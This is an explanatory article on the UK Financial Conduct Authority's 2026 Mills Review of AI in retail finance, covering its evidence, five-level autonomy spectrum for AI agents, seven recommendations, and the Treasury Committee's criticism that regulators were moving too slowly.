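# The Mills Review: the UK Financial Conduct Authority's inquiry into advanced AI and retail finance

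## What the Mills Review is and how it was carried out

The Mills Review is an inquiry into how advances in artificial intelligence could change retail financial services in the United Kingdom by 2030 and beyond. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, commissioned it in late 2025. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led it. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), came out on 6 July 2026. It runs to about 140 pages and makes seven recommendations to the FCA's Board, which can reject them.

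Retail financial services are the banking, payments, credit, insurance, savings, investments, pensions and advice that firms sell to individuals and small businesses. Banks have long used statistical models to score loan applications and spot fraud. The Review is mainly concerned with a newer technology, AI agents, which can use tools and take actions towards a goal as well as answer questions. A chatbot can explain how a savings account works, whereas an agent with access to a customer's bank account could find a better rate, open a new account, move the money, and repeat this whenever rates changed.

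### The FCA and its neighbours

The FCA regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. A company generally needs the FCA's authorisation to lend to consumers, broker insurance or advise on pensions, and the FCA can then set rules for it, inspect it and fine it. Parliament has told the FCA to protect consumers and the integrity of markets, and to promote competition. It has also given the FCA a secondary objective of supporting the international competitiveness and growth of the economy, which helps explain why a report about consumers contains so much about growth.

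Three other public bodies come up repeatedly. The Bank of England, the central bank, looks after the stability of the whole financial system. Breeden's *Agents of change* (2026), a speech by its deputy governor for financial stability at a European Central Bank forum a week before the Review came out, discusses AI from that perspective. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank, checks that individual banks and insurers hold enough capital to survive losses. The Treasury, the government's finance ministry, prepares the legislation under which the regulators work and decides which activities need authorisation.

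When a bank puts an AI system in charge of its lending, different authorities deal with different problems. The FCA deals with a system that misleads borrowers about the cost of their loans, and the PRA with one that lends so badly that the bank might fail. If a dozen banks use the same system and all stop lending in the same week, the Bank of England has to deal with the result. If the system belongs to a technology company that no financial regulator supervises, only the Treasury can change the law to bring that company under supervision, though the FCA can recommend the change.

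Mills said at the start, in the speech *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services* (2026), that the FCA did not regulate AI as a whole and should not. The Information Commissioner's Office oversees data protection, and the Competition and Markets Authority oversees competition across the wider economy. Much of what Mills later recommended therefore needs the cooperation of other bodies.

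### The FCA's AI work before the Review

The FCA had already opened an AI Lab in 2024, a programme for studying the technology with firms, academics and other regulators. One part of the Lab is the Supercharged Sandbox, where firms can build and try out early ideas using data from the FCA. Rusu (2025) announced in *Supercharging the digital sandbox* that firms would also have access to tools from the chipmaker Nvidia. In January 2026 the FCA showed the work of a group of 23 firms, selected from 132 applicants. Another part of the Lab, AI Live Testing, is for firms closer to launch, which test their systems with the FCA's involvement.

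In April 2026, while the Review was under way, the FCA enlarged both schemes. A second group of firms entered AI Live Testing. The FCA expected an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA speech on the next phase of fintech innovation* (2026). Mills made scaling up the Lab one of his seven recommendations well before that evaluation was due.

### From commission to publication

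News of the Review came on 24 November 2025, when *FCA consumers and competition head departing to lead review on AI* (Purkess, 2025) reported that Mills was stepping down from his post and would lead a review of AI. Mills had joined the FCA in 2018 and had run its work on consumers and competition since 2020.

The public part began two months later with an engagement paper, a document in which the regulator sets out its thinking and asks for views. The FCA's timeline in *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) gives the paper's opening date as 26 January 2026, but the paper itself, the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), is dated 27 January. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) confirms that the FCA announced the Review on 27 January. Mills gave his speech on 28 January to firms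 from the Supercharged Sandbox.

Mills set out four themes in the paper. The first was technology, including which kinds of AI would matter most after 2030 and how far agents would go. He allowed for futures ranging from slow, incremental change to "non-human intelligence surpassing human reasoning". The second theme was firms and markets. He asked whether AI would make it easier or harder for new companies to compete, whether customers would see any of the savings in lower prices, and who would hold the main relationship with the customer: today's banks and insurers, large technology companies, new specialists, or the customer's own AI agent. The third theme, consumers, covered how AI could help or harm people's finances and how it might change their behaviour. The fourth was regulation, where he asked whether the existing rules could manage future risks and how the FCA might use AI in its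 own supervision and enforcement.

Respondents had four weeks, until 24 February. FCA researchers held focus groups in March, and a consumer survey followed in late April. The Board discussed a draft on 25 June, and the FCA published the report on 6 July, with an event to discuss it the same day. The process took a little over five months from the engagement paper to the finished report, which is quick for a regulator. It took place under some political pressure. The Treasury Committee of the House of Commons had been examining the FCA's approach to AI, and Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) noted that MPs had criticised the regulators before the report appeared.

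### Scope and evidence

Mills excluded both wholesale markets, where banks, fund managers and large companies deal with one another, and the broader effects of AI on society, such as job losses. He could still consider either where it affected retail customers. He gave the example of cheap AI investment tools, which might bring many more ordinary people into the stock market. The FCA said in its launch announcement, *Mills Review to consider how AI will reshape retail financial services*, that it was doing separate work on AI in wholesale trading.

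The limit is reasonable for a project of this length, but it leaves out effects on employment that matter to retail finance. A household's ability to repay its debts depends a good deal on whether its members have work, and an AI that took over a large share of office jobs would change retail lending more than any savings app. Mills reports that respondents themselves expect changes in employment and incomes to feed back into retail finance, though he notes that they had fewer concrete opinions on this than on anything else.

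Besides meetings, panels and roundtables, the Review is based on four bodies of evidence. The largest is 140 written submissions from financial firms, trade associations, consumer groups, technology companies and others. These organisations had something at stake and the time to write in, so their submissions are useful for learning what they want but are weak evidence about the market itself. Mills's summary of the submissions also gives few numbers, mostly using phrases such as "many respondents", and some of its figures are hard to interpret. For example, he reports "around 75% certainty amongst respondents" that markets will fragment, which might mean that three quarters of them expected it or that they were on average 75% sure.

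The eight focus groups met in London and Leeds between 10 and 18 March. The FCA's researchers recruited people of different ages, with varying confidence about money and experience of AI, and showed them examples of what AI might do with their finances. The researchers found the participants' views tentative and sometimes contradictory. Focus groups can show how people reason but not how common a view is, so Mills used the survey for that. The research company Yonder Consulting ran it online among 5,026 people with bank accounts.

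The fourth body of evidence is a comparison of how other countries regulate AI. Mills sorts national approaches by scope and style. Scope is whether one law covers the whole economy or each sector's regulator handles AI in its own field. Style ranges from detailed rules, to a focus on outcomes, to voluntary codes. The United Kingdom is among the countries that leave AI to sector regulators and judge firms by outcomes. Mills expects no international consensus by 2030, so the comparison gives the FCA alternatives to consider but no common standard to adopt.

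For his account of what AI systems can do, Mills drew largely on published research by others, such as Stanford University's annual AI Index.

### Whose view the report is

The report is advice to the FCA's Board. It is not FCA policy and creates no rules or obligations for firms. Mills writes in the foreword that decisions on his recommendations rest with the Board and the Executive (the FCA's senior management). His glossary includes a warning that its definitions should not be taken as a fixed FCA position.

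The Board also held back from committing to the recommendations. According to the minutes of its June 2026 meeting, members acknowledged the "importance and value" of the draft but agreed that they needed to reflect further. They asked the Executive to study the recommendations over the summer and report back so that the Board could agree how to take them forward. On publication day the Board's Chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills for a "rich, comprehensive report" and said that the recommendations built on work the FCA was already doing, but his statement, published with the report, did not commit the Board to any of them. In the same announcement, the FCA said it would publish a separate document on good and poor practice in the use of AI later in 2026.

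Mills described himself in the foreword as "an almost former regulator", and the June meeting was his last with the Board. Because he was leaving, he could speak more freely than someone who had to carry out his own proposals, but he will not be there to argue for them.

Mills was not an outsider, though. He had led the FCA's work on the Consumer Duty, one of the main sets of rules under review, and he writes that he was proud to help build the approach behind it. The engagement paper had also limited the Review's scope. It repeated that the FCA did not plan extra regulation for AI, and it said that recommending major changes to regulation or law would be "premature". The report's conclusion that the regulatory framework "remains sound" therefore confirms the Review's starting position. That conclusion may well be right, and most of the respondents shared it, but the Review never compared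 the existing rules with a detailed alternative, such as a dedicated AI law for finance.

### The rules under review

Most of the argument over the Review is about how well six existing pieces of regulation will work once software starts to act for people.

The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that do not. A company falls inside it if, as a business, it carries on a listed activity, such as arranging investments, in relation to a listed product. The test depends on the company's activity, whatever technology it uses, so a firm that gives investment advice through an AI system faces the same test as one that employs human advisers.

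Investments and pensions are also subject to the advice/guidance boundary. Regulated advice is a personal recommendation that takes account of the customer's circumstances, such as "you should move your pension into this fund". Guidance is information, or help in narrowing down the options, that stops short of such a recommendation, such as "these are the three things to check before you move a pension". Only about 9% of consumers get traditional regulated advice.

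Targeted support is the FCA's attempt to help some of the other 91%. It is a regulated service in which a firm makes suggestions designed for a group of customers with shared characteristics, such as people in their fifties who are paying too little into a pension. These suggestions go further than guidance but are not based on a full assessment of the individual. The service was very new when Mills reported. According to its November 2025 minutes, the FCA's Board approved near-final rules for publication that December. The final rules were to follow in February 2026, once the Treasury's legislation was in place.

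The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA divides these outcomes into four areas: products that meet customers' needs, fair value for the price, communications people can understand, and proper support after the sale. Firms can largely decide how to achieve them. For example, a bank may use a chatbot to answer complaints if it can show that customers are no worse served.

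Under the Senior Managers Regime, named executives are personally accountable for particular areas of a firm. The FCA must approve them, a formal document sets out each executive's responsibilities, and each must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in their area. If a lending system goes wrong, the regulator can ask the responsible executive what they did to prevent it.

Under the Critical Third Parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier to financial firms, such as a large cloud computing company, if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England then oversee the services it provides to the sector. Financial firms remain responsible for their own preparations for a supplier's failure. The Treasury had not yet used this power when the Board met in June 2026, but the FCA's chief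 executive told members that he expected the first designations in July.

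## The Review's case for adapting existing rules

Mills would keep this framework and adapt it. He argues that AI will remain part of retail finance and could fix some of the market's oldest failures. He also argues that the FCA can extend its rules about outcomes to cover AI if it prepares now.

### AI cannot be "switched off"

In the foreword, Mills quotes his mother as saying of AI, "you cannot switch it off, can you?" He writes that nearly everyone he consulted agreed with her, whether they liked the technology or not. He concludes that the FCA should stop asking whether to allow AI and ask whom it will serve, and his own answer is citizens.

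This argument works better for some uses of AI than for others. The FCA cannot stop people from asking ChatGPT about their pensions, so it has little choice but to plan for that. But it has power over the firms it authorises, and could, for example, forbid lenders from letting software refuse a loan without a person's agreement. The fact that AI is here to stay therefore does not settle how freely a bank should be able to use it. Mills partly accepts this, writing that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well" with the present framework or with British attitudes.

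Mills is more worried about time. More than 20 frontier models, the most capable of their day, came out while he was working on the Review, and business models may become established before the FCA gets to them. He therefore wants the FCA to speed up the groundwork, such as agreeing how a bank can tell that an AI agent really acts for the customer it names, without rushing to write rules. If a chatbot company began taking commission from insurers for referring customers, for example, the FCA would find the arrangement easier to deal with while it was new than after millions of people had come to rely on it. Mills also expects early certainty about the rules to attract investment, which is relevant to the FCA's growth objective.

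### The failures AI might mend

Mills gives long-standing failures in retail markets as the reason for the FCA to help AI along. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, according to the FCA's Financial Lives survey of May 2024. Just 30% of people hold life insurance or income protection, which replaces part of a person's earnings if illness stops them working. About £300bn of savings sits in low-interest accounts, and around 900,000 people have no bank account. Customers also seldom switch providers. Mills attributes much of this to firms knowing more than their customers and to the effort of comparing products. Software with access to a person's finances could compare products for them.

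The case is strongest for savings. If agents moved the whole £300bn into accounts paying one percentage point more, savers would gain £3bn a year. They would gain that much only if banks kept offering the better rates, which banks may be able to afford partly because so many other customers leave their money where it earns little. Mills himself points out that agents constantly moving money could change prices and products in savings and insurance.

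AI's effect on the other gaps is harder to predict. Some of the 70% without life or income cover may not need it, since a single person with no dependants has little use for life insurance. Someone with no bank account has nothing in the banking system for an agent to manage, and may also lack the phone or identity documents an app would require. Greg Davies, head of behavioural finance at Oxford Risk, doubts that "giving everyone a plausible-sounding chatbot" will close the advice gap. In *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, a trade-press round-up of reactions by International Adviser, he argues that AI improves results only when its designers build it around a real understanding of the client.

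Mills also sees a danger that people who can pay for the best tools will do better than people who cannot. That is one reason he proposes a free public service.

### Rules about outcomes

Mills is confident in the existing rules because they prescribe results rather than methods. Suppose a rule required insurers to give every customer a two-page summary before a sale. If customers used AI agents to shop, insurers could comply without any person reading the summary. The Consumer Duty instead requires firms to communicate so that customers can make informed decisions, however the sale takes place. Likewise, under the Senior Managers Regime, a named executive is accountable for a bank's lending whether staff or software approve the loans. No firm that responded to the Review asked to change this model of accountability.

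The rules may still apply even as firms find it harder to show that they have followed them. It is unclear what counts as an informed decision when an agent has made thousands of small choices for a customer who consented once, a year ago. If an insurer's AI quotes every household a different price, the FCA may struggle to tell whether the differences fairly reflect risk or include an extra charge that buys the customer nothing. Mills raises both difficulties but regards the framework itself as sound. He treats them as problems in applying it, which clearer guidance can ease.

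Mills's distinction between the framework and its application makes his conclusion too hard to challenge, because if every difficulty counts as one of application, none could show that the framework is unsound. But he does not hold to the distinction throughout. He writes that the framework suits a system in which people make and approve the decisions, and he expects "structural mismatch" in some places as AI takes over more of them. He treats the existing duties on authorised firms as adequate for now, but he asks the FCA to consider seeking new legal powers from the government, largely to deal with companies it does not authorise.

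### The autonomy spectrum

According to Mills, how long the present rules remain adequate depends on how much people delegate to AI. He measures this on a five-level "autonomy spectrum", for which he cites Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Each level is named after the human's role. Renewing a home insurance policy can illustrate all five.

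At level 1 the human is the operator and uses AI as a tool. A customer receives a renewal letter, asks a chatbot what "accidental damage" means, and does everything else herself.

At level 2 the human is a collaborator who plans and acts together with the AI. She pastes in the renewal quote and two rival quotes, and the AI sets them side by side. When she mentions an expensive bicycle, the AI drops the policy that would not cover the bicycle.

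At level 3 the AI takes the lead and the customer acts as a consultant. The AI collects quotes before the old policy runs out and draws up a plan for switching. Along the way, it asks the customer for her preferences, such as how much of any claim she is willing to pay herself.

At level 4 the human is the approver. The AI fills in the application and prepares the payment, but nothing goes through until the human agrees.

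At level 5 the human is an observer. For example, a customer tells the agent once to keep her house insured for under £400 a year with no loss of cover. Every year the agent renews or switches the policy, pays, and sends her a note afterwards.

The risks change from level to level. At level 1 the main danger is a wrong explanation, and by level 3 the customer may be following recommendations that she no longer questions. If the AI wrongly states on an insurance form that her house has never flooded, at level 4 she can catch the mistake by reading the form before she approves it. At level 5 she may discover it only when she makes a claim. Mills therefore expects worries about accuracy to give way to harder questions about consent and who must put things right.

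Mills expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous, and he does not predict that every use of AI will reach the top of the scale. The scale also does not measure how much is at stake. An agent that recommends transferring a whole pension may only be at level 3, yet it could do far more damage than a level 5 agent that renews a £300 policy within fixed limits. Mills deals with this separately, and expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks and keep tighter control over actions that are high in value or matter a good deal to the customer.

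Mills defines level 3 inconsistently. In his executive summary, the consultant is the AI, which compares options and makes recommendations "while the human decides". In the chapter that introduces the scale, the consultant is the human, who gives guidance while the AI leads, as in the insurance example. The chapter's version fits the scale better, because the other four names all describe the human. A customer who hears a recommendation and then chooses a policy has clearly made the decision, but one who has only told an AI agent her preferences may not have. Mills makes a similar mistake when he writes that the FCA itself should move towards "AI as Approver", since he recommends that AI prepare supervisory actions and human supervisors approve them.

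### Where the rules come under strain

Mills rates how well each of five regimes would work at each of the five levels. One of them, operational resilience, requires firms to identify the services whose failure would cause intolerable harm and decide how long each could be out of action before that harm occurred. The Critical Third Parties regime supplements operational resilience. The table below shortens Mills's wording and lists the regimes that come under strain earliest at the top.

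| Regime | 1: Operator | 2: Collaborator | 3: Consultant | 4: Approver | 5: Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Pressure point | Possible system-level failure |
| Regulatory perimeter | Effective | More complex | Emerging pressure point | Pressure point | Possible mismatch with the market |
| Advice/guidance boundary and targeted support | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point | Possible regulatory arbitrage |
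| Senior Managers Regime | Effective | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point |
| Consumer Duty | Effective | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point |

Regulatory arbitrage here means doing outside the rules what competitors have to do inside them.

The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty remain workable the longest as AI becomes more autonomous, because both concern the conduct of an authorised firm. While a person at the bank makes each lending decision, the FCA has someone to question and probably a record of the reasons. At level 4, staff may approve more decisions than they can properly check. At level 5, the bank may struggle to show that anyone had real control, even though an executive is still accountable under the rules.

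Operational resilience comes under strain earlier because it depends heavily on how many firms share a supplier. Suppose twenty banks use the same company's model to summarise customers' complaints. All are at level 1, yet an outage would interrupt the work at all twenty at once, and no bank could prevent that by running its own systems well. Mills accordingly does not rate operational resilience as effective without qualification at any level in the table. Greater autonomy adds to the danger because faults can spread through connected systems before anyone steps in. But a supervisor would learn at least as much from a table that plotted strain against the number of firms using each model.

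The perimeter comes under strain early for a different reason: the AI often belongs to a company outside it. A chatbot that recommends one of three investment funds to someone, based on what she has typed about her finances, comes close to doing a regulated adviser's job, but its maker may owe her none of an adviser's duties. This can happen at level 3, long before she lets any software move her money. The advice/guidance boundary comes under strain at about the same point, once the AI's recommendations become personal.

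Matthew Gregory, a partner at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reads the table similarly. In comments published by International Adviser, he identified operational resilience and the perimeter as the regimes under pressure in the near term.

Introducing his recommendations, Mills writes that the FCA's existing tools "continue to operate effectively" at the first three levels, but his table supports this for only two of the five regimes. Even for those two, the rating at level 3 depends on the easier definition of that level, in which AI recommends and the human decides. If the AI leads and the human only offers guidance, a senior manager would find it harder to show that staff were in control.

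### What the ratings rest on

The ratings are Mills's judgements. He gives no scoring criteria with the table and does not explain how "increasing complexity" differs from a "pressure point". The evidence behind the ratings also varies from row to row.

For the Senior Managers Regime, Mills relies largely on the agreement of most respondents, many of whom had reason to prefer rules they already knew. He also cites academic work such as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which supports the worry about higher levels of autonomy but does not show at which level British rules would begin to fail. The evidence on operational resilience is more direct, because it comes from firms, which ought to know who their suppliers are. They told the Review that they depended on a core group of American models and a few very large cloud companies. On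 the perimeter, Mills has survey evidence that people already use general-purpose AI tools for financial decisions, which shows that the tools have influence but not how much harm they cause.

The ratings for levels 4 and 5 are closer to forecasts. In the survey evidence Mills cites, more than half of industry respondents were piloting or using AI agents, but mostly for limited purposes and under human oversight. Supervisors therefore have little experience of the arrangements that Mills expects to cause the most trouble. He also accepts that the technology could remove some of these problems. Models that are easier to understand, or better tools for checking them, would help executives show that they had taken reasonable steps.

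The FCA could test part of the table now by choosing a firm whose AI prepares loan decisions for staff to approve, sampling its refused applications, and asking the responsible executive to reconstruct the reason for each refusal. If the executive could not do it, the Senior Managers Regime would deserve a worse rating at level 4 than Mills gives it. Success would be some evidence that the existing rules can be adapted as far as he thinks.

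### Four shifts and seven recommendations

Mills expects the steady improvement of AI to drive four shifts in retail finance by 2030:

- Firms will use AI in almost every function, and their staff will move from doing the work towards supervising it.
- Consumers will hand more of their financial lives to agents that act within agreed limits.
- Companies that control the AI customers talk to will gain influence over which products those customers see.
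- Criminals will use AI to make fraud and cyberattacks cheaper and more convincing, while defenders use it to detect and stop them.

His seven recommendations to the FCA are as follows:

1. Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, beginning with a review of general-purpose AI tools.
2. Strengthen coordination with other authorities, in Britain and abroad, over risks that affect the whole system.
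3. Monitor the move towards more autonomous AI and clarify how the existing rules apply to it.
4. Scale up the AI Lab so that the FCA can assess AI models for itself.
5. Lay the foundations for agentic finance, including ways to identify agents and establish who answers for them.
6. Build an agentic supervisory model, in which AI agents help the FCA's staff to watch firms and markets.
7. Develop a free, public-interest AI service that helps people to manage their money.

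Mills recommends only that the FCA should "consider" each step. He sets a deadline for just one, the perimeter review, which he wants finished within three to six months of his report, by 6 January 2027 at the latest. He writes that the FCA can adjust the whole package to its capacity and its appetite for risk, and that it could do most of the work under its existing powers. This flexibility makes the recommendations easy to accept, but it will also make it hard to tell whether the FCA has carried them out.

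### The FCA's response since July 2026

On publication day, Alder, the Board's Chair, was warmer about the Review's general approach than about any particular recommendation. In a statement reproduced in International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*, Alder said that relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime had been "critical" to keeping pace with change. Some in the industry thought the Board had made a firmer promise than it actually had. According to International Adviser, John Allan of the Investment Association, which represents fund managers, praised "the FCA's commitment" to secure the perimeter, scale up the AI Lab and develop AI tools for supervision.

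Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a fuller response on 19 October in the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). She said the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

This could mean that the FCA has accepted six proposals and begun to carry them out, or that it considers them covered by projects it already had. Alder's comment in July that the recommendations built on existing work suggests the second reading is at least partly right. EconoTimes does not name the seventh recommendation. The public AI service is the most likely candidate, because it would take the FCA furthest from its ordinary work as a regulator, but this is a guess.

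The clearest result so far is a set of examples of how firms use AI, which the FCA had promised in July. They cover testing results across different groups of customers, assigning responsibility within the firm and preparing for disruptions to service. They add no new requirements, and the FCA still holds firms responsible for AI services they obtain from other companies. The rules stay as they are and the FCA explains how to follow them, which is close to what Mills wanted under recommendation 3.

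Rusu also addressed recommendation 5, on the foundations of agentic finance. The FCA will work with industry, other regulators and the leading AI laboratories on a framework for agents that act on customers' behalf. Rusu added that reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses, and asked the makers of general-purpose AI tools to attach clear disclaimers to financial information. The FCA set no deadline for the framework or the disclaimers.

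The FCA and the Bank of England planned to publish a joint survey of firms' use of AI in the week of 26 October. They last reported on the subject in November 2024, when such surveys barely mentioned AI agents, so the new one could help show how far firms have moved along Mills's spectrum.

EconoTimes mentions no budget for any of the six recommendations, although the agentic supervisory model alone would require new systems, better data from firms and extensive staff training. Its account of the speech also doesn't mention the extra legal powers that Mills suggested the FCA might seek. In June, the Board had put off its decision until the Executive reported back. Rusu spoke as a member of that Executive, and incorporating a recommendation into current work is a weaker commitment than a Board decision with a budget and a date.

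## The case that regulators are moving too slowly

Nine months before Rusu's speech, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the FCA and other financial authorities of waiting too long. This cross-party House of Commons committee is independent of the Treasury and examines its work, along with that of the Bank of England and the FCA. It began an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025 and published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), on 20 January, a week before the FCA launched the Mills Review. The Committee cannot impose legal duties, but by convention ministers and regulators respond publicly to its reports.

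### The Committee's charge

The inquiry asked whether regulators should do more to manage AI's effects on consumers and financial stability. According to the law firm HFW's *AI in financial services*, the Committee decided that regulators were not "doing enough". The Committee mainly criticised the authorities for taking a "wait and see" approach, which it said exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

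About three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI when the Committee wrote. It worried that people might never learn why software had refused them a loan or raised their premium, and that finely tailored insurance prices might shut out customers who were already badly served. It was also concerned about misleading financial advice from chatbots, more convincing fraud, and British finance's dependence on a few American technology companies.

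The case for acting early holds even if AI does not become much more capable, because rules about outcomes work largely after the event: a firm acts, some customers suffer, they complain, and the regulator investigates. Suppose a lender's software handles 500,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them, or 5,000, because it misreads irregular earnings. Each of these applicants sees only a refusal, and most will probably blame their own credit history. Few will complain, so the FCA will have little to investigate. A regulator that waits for evidence of harm may therefore be slowest to act on the kinds of harm that customers struggle to notice.

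The FCA can look for such errors without waiting for complaints, by demanding a lender's data or testing its system. The example therefore supports active supervision as much as new rules, but it still shows why a shortage of complaints should not reassure anyone.

The Committee made four requests:

- The FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the rules on consumer protection and individual accountability apply to firms' use of AI.
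- The Bank of England and the FCA should carry out stress tests designed specifically for AI. The Committee set no date for these.
- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers under the Critical Third Parties regime by the end of 2026.
- The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, should monitor that regime and, if necessary, formally recommend that the Treasury speed up.

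None of these required a new law. The Committee accepted the existing framework more than its language suggested, and mainly wanted the authorities to explain it, test it and use the powers they already had.

### The official replies

The Treasury Committee published the replies on 16 April in *AI in financial services* (2026). Wiles's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that all three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label. The Treasury said it supported safe adoption of AI rather than adoption at any cost, and that regulated firms already had to manage the risks of the technology they used. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) adds that the Treasury expected to make its first decisions on critical suppliers during 2026. This did not commit the Treasury to designating the companies the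 Committee had in mind.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) listed the Bank's work, including a 2022 joint paper with the FCA on how the rules applied to AI and 2023 principles for how banks should manage the risks of their models. Since April 2025 the Financial Policy Committee had been monitoring four areas: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, reliance on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. A taskforce of officials and firms had also written two severe but plausible cyberattack scenarios for firms to use in their own tests.

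This list shows that the Bank had not ignored AI, but much of it consists of studies, meetings and voluntary material. The 2023 principles are the main exception, because the PRA treats them as expectations when it supervises banks. The Committee's label combined two complaints, that the authorities were not paying attention and that they were not acting, and Breeden's letter answers the first much better than the second.

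The letter also contains some evidence that the FCA has moved slowly. Respondents to the 2022 paper had suggested that live guidance or examples of best practice would help, because the technology was changing so quickly. The FCA published an update in 2024 on how its rules applied to AI, but it did not publish its collection of good and poor practice until October 2026, four years after the paper.

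Breeden's main defence was that the evidence suggested financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that threatened the system. But she expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and wrote that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified". She did not say what would justify action. The Bank could have named a trigger, such as a certain share of large banks relying on one company's model for lending decisions. Without one, outsiders cannot tell, until something goes wrong, whether the Bank is being patient or moving too slowly.

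The Bank's response on stress testing differed from what the Committee had requested. In a stress test, firms usually work out how they would cope with a specified shock. Breeden agreed that such tests were valuable, but described scenario analysis that would guide the Bank's own thinking and then feed into its wider stress tests. The Bank was also adding AI to some cyber and operational tests and simulating how trading agents might all move the same way at once. This work may be more useful than a single AI-specific test, since a shock could come from falling share prices as easily as from faulty software, but it does not commit any bank to showing how it would cope with a failure of its own AI.

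The FCA repeated that its rules already covered firms' use of AI, and cited its testing schemes. It welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which deals mainly with illegal content and the protection of children. That law would help against a chatbot used for fraud, but would do little about one that gave mistaken pension advice with no fraud involved. The FCA also told the Committee that the Mills Review would strengthen its evidence. This was an awkward response to the criticism that it was waiting too long, because the review had not yet reported, although it finished within three months.

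### What the authorities had done by December 2026

The FCA met the most important deadline. On 19 October it published *AI in financial services* (2026), the set of examples that Rusu presented in her speech. It drew the examples from its supervision, its contact with industry and the AI Lab.

In an analysis carried by LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins connects the publication with the Committee's request. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers; governance and accountability; and operational resilience. The first two closely match the subjects the Committee had named.

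It is more doubtful that the examples amount to "comprehensive" guidance, because they add no requirements and a firm whose system resembles none of them still has to work out the rules for itself. But Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision of firms' AI, and advises firms to compare each of their uses with the examples and prepare evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations. A compliance department that follows this advice will treat the examples much like rules, so they may have more influence than their legal status implies.

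On 24 November the FCA published a second document, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy AI agents in financial services. Firms that use agents, and their senior managers, keep their regulatory obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (2026) reports that the FCA also expects firms to communicate transparently with customers.

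The FCA acted quickly by the usual standards of regulation, since few customers yet have agents that spend their money. But it has very different powers over the three groups it addressed. It can fine a bank that ignores its expectations, or restrict the bank's business. A technology company that carries out no regulated activity can generally ignore those expectations without penalty from the FCA.

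By early December, the Committee had received most of the guidance it had asked for, on time. It had received only a partial answer on stress testing. The Treasury had committed to making its first decisions on critical suppliers within the year.

### Does "should consider" answer the charge?

The Committee wrote that the authorities "must" act and set dates for two of its requests. Mills asked the FCA only to "consider" each step and gave a date for just one. As an adviser he could not instruct the Board, but he could have proposed a date for every step.

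Readers have sometimes described the Mills Review as firmer than it is. Its one dated recommendation is that the FCA consider reviewing the perimeter within three to six months, but A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA "will review" it in that time.

Delay could matter most to consumers in the perimeter review, because it concerns companies the FCA does not supervise. If the FCA found a serious gap there, closing it might require legislation. On 22 October, with the review due within three months, the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

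Woodroffe does not speak for the Board, and the FCA could change its position if the review turned up strong evidence. Taken at face value, however, her answer means the FCA has already settled one of the questions the review ought to examine. The FCA could still clarify where the present boundary lies, but it would no longer ask for the boundary to move. The critics' complaint on this point is stronger since the Review, because the FCA can no longer reply that it is waiting for Mills.

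### Documented and predicted harms

The best evidence of a present problem is that many people don't know when they are protected. In July, the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. According to EconoTimes, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated. In the larger survey that the FCA commissioned for the Mills Review, only 40% of respondents correctly answered that a person advised about investments by a general-purpose AI tool would have no formal route to redress.

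These figures show that people misunderstand their protections, not that they have suffered losses as a result. Someone who wrongly believes that an ombudsman would hear her complaint may still receive good information, but she may also take a risk she would have avoided had she known the truth. Better disclaimers might correct her belief without giving her any more protection.

Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expect it to respond through supervision and enforcement. Failings on that scale suggest that firms found the existing rules harder to apply than the authorities had claimed. But the FCA found the failings under those rules and can punish them without new ones. A fine for a badly controlled lending model would be better evidence that the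 framework works than any further guidance.

The number of failings alone does not measure how much customers were harmed. A missing test record and a system that overcharges disabled customers might both be failings, but their consequences would be very different.

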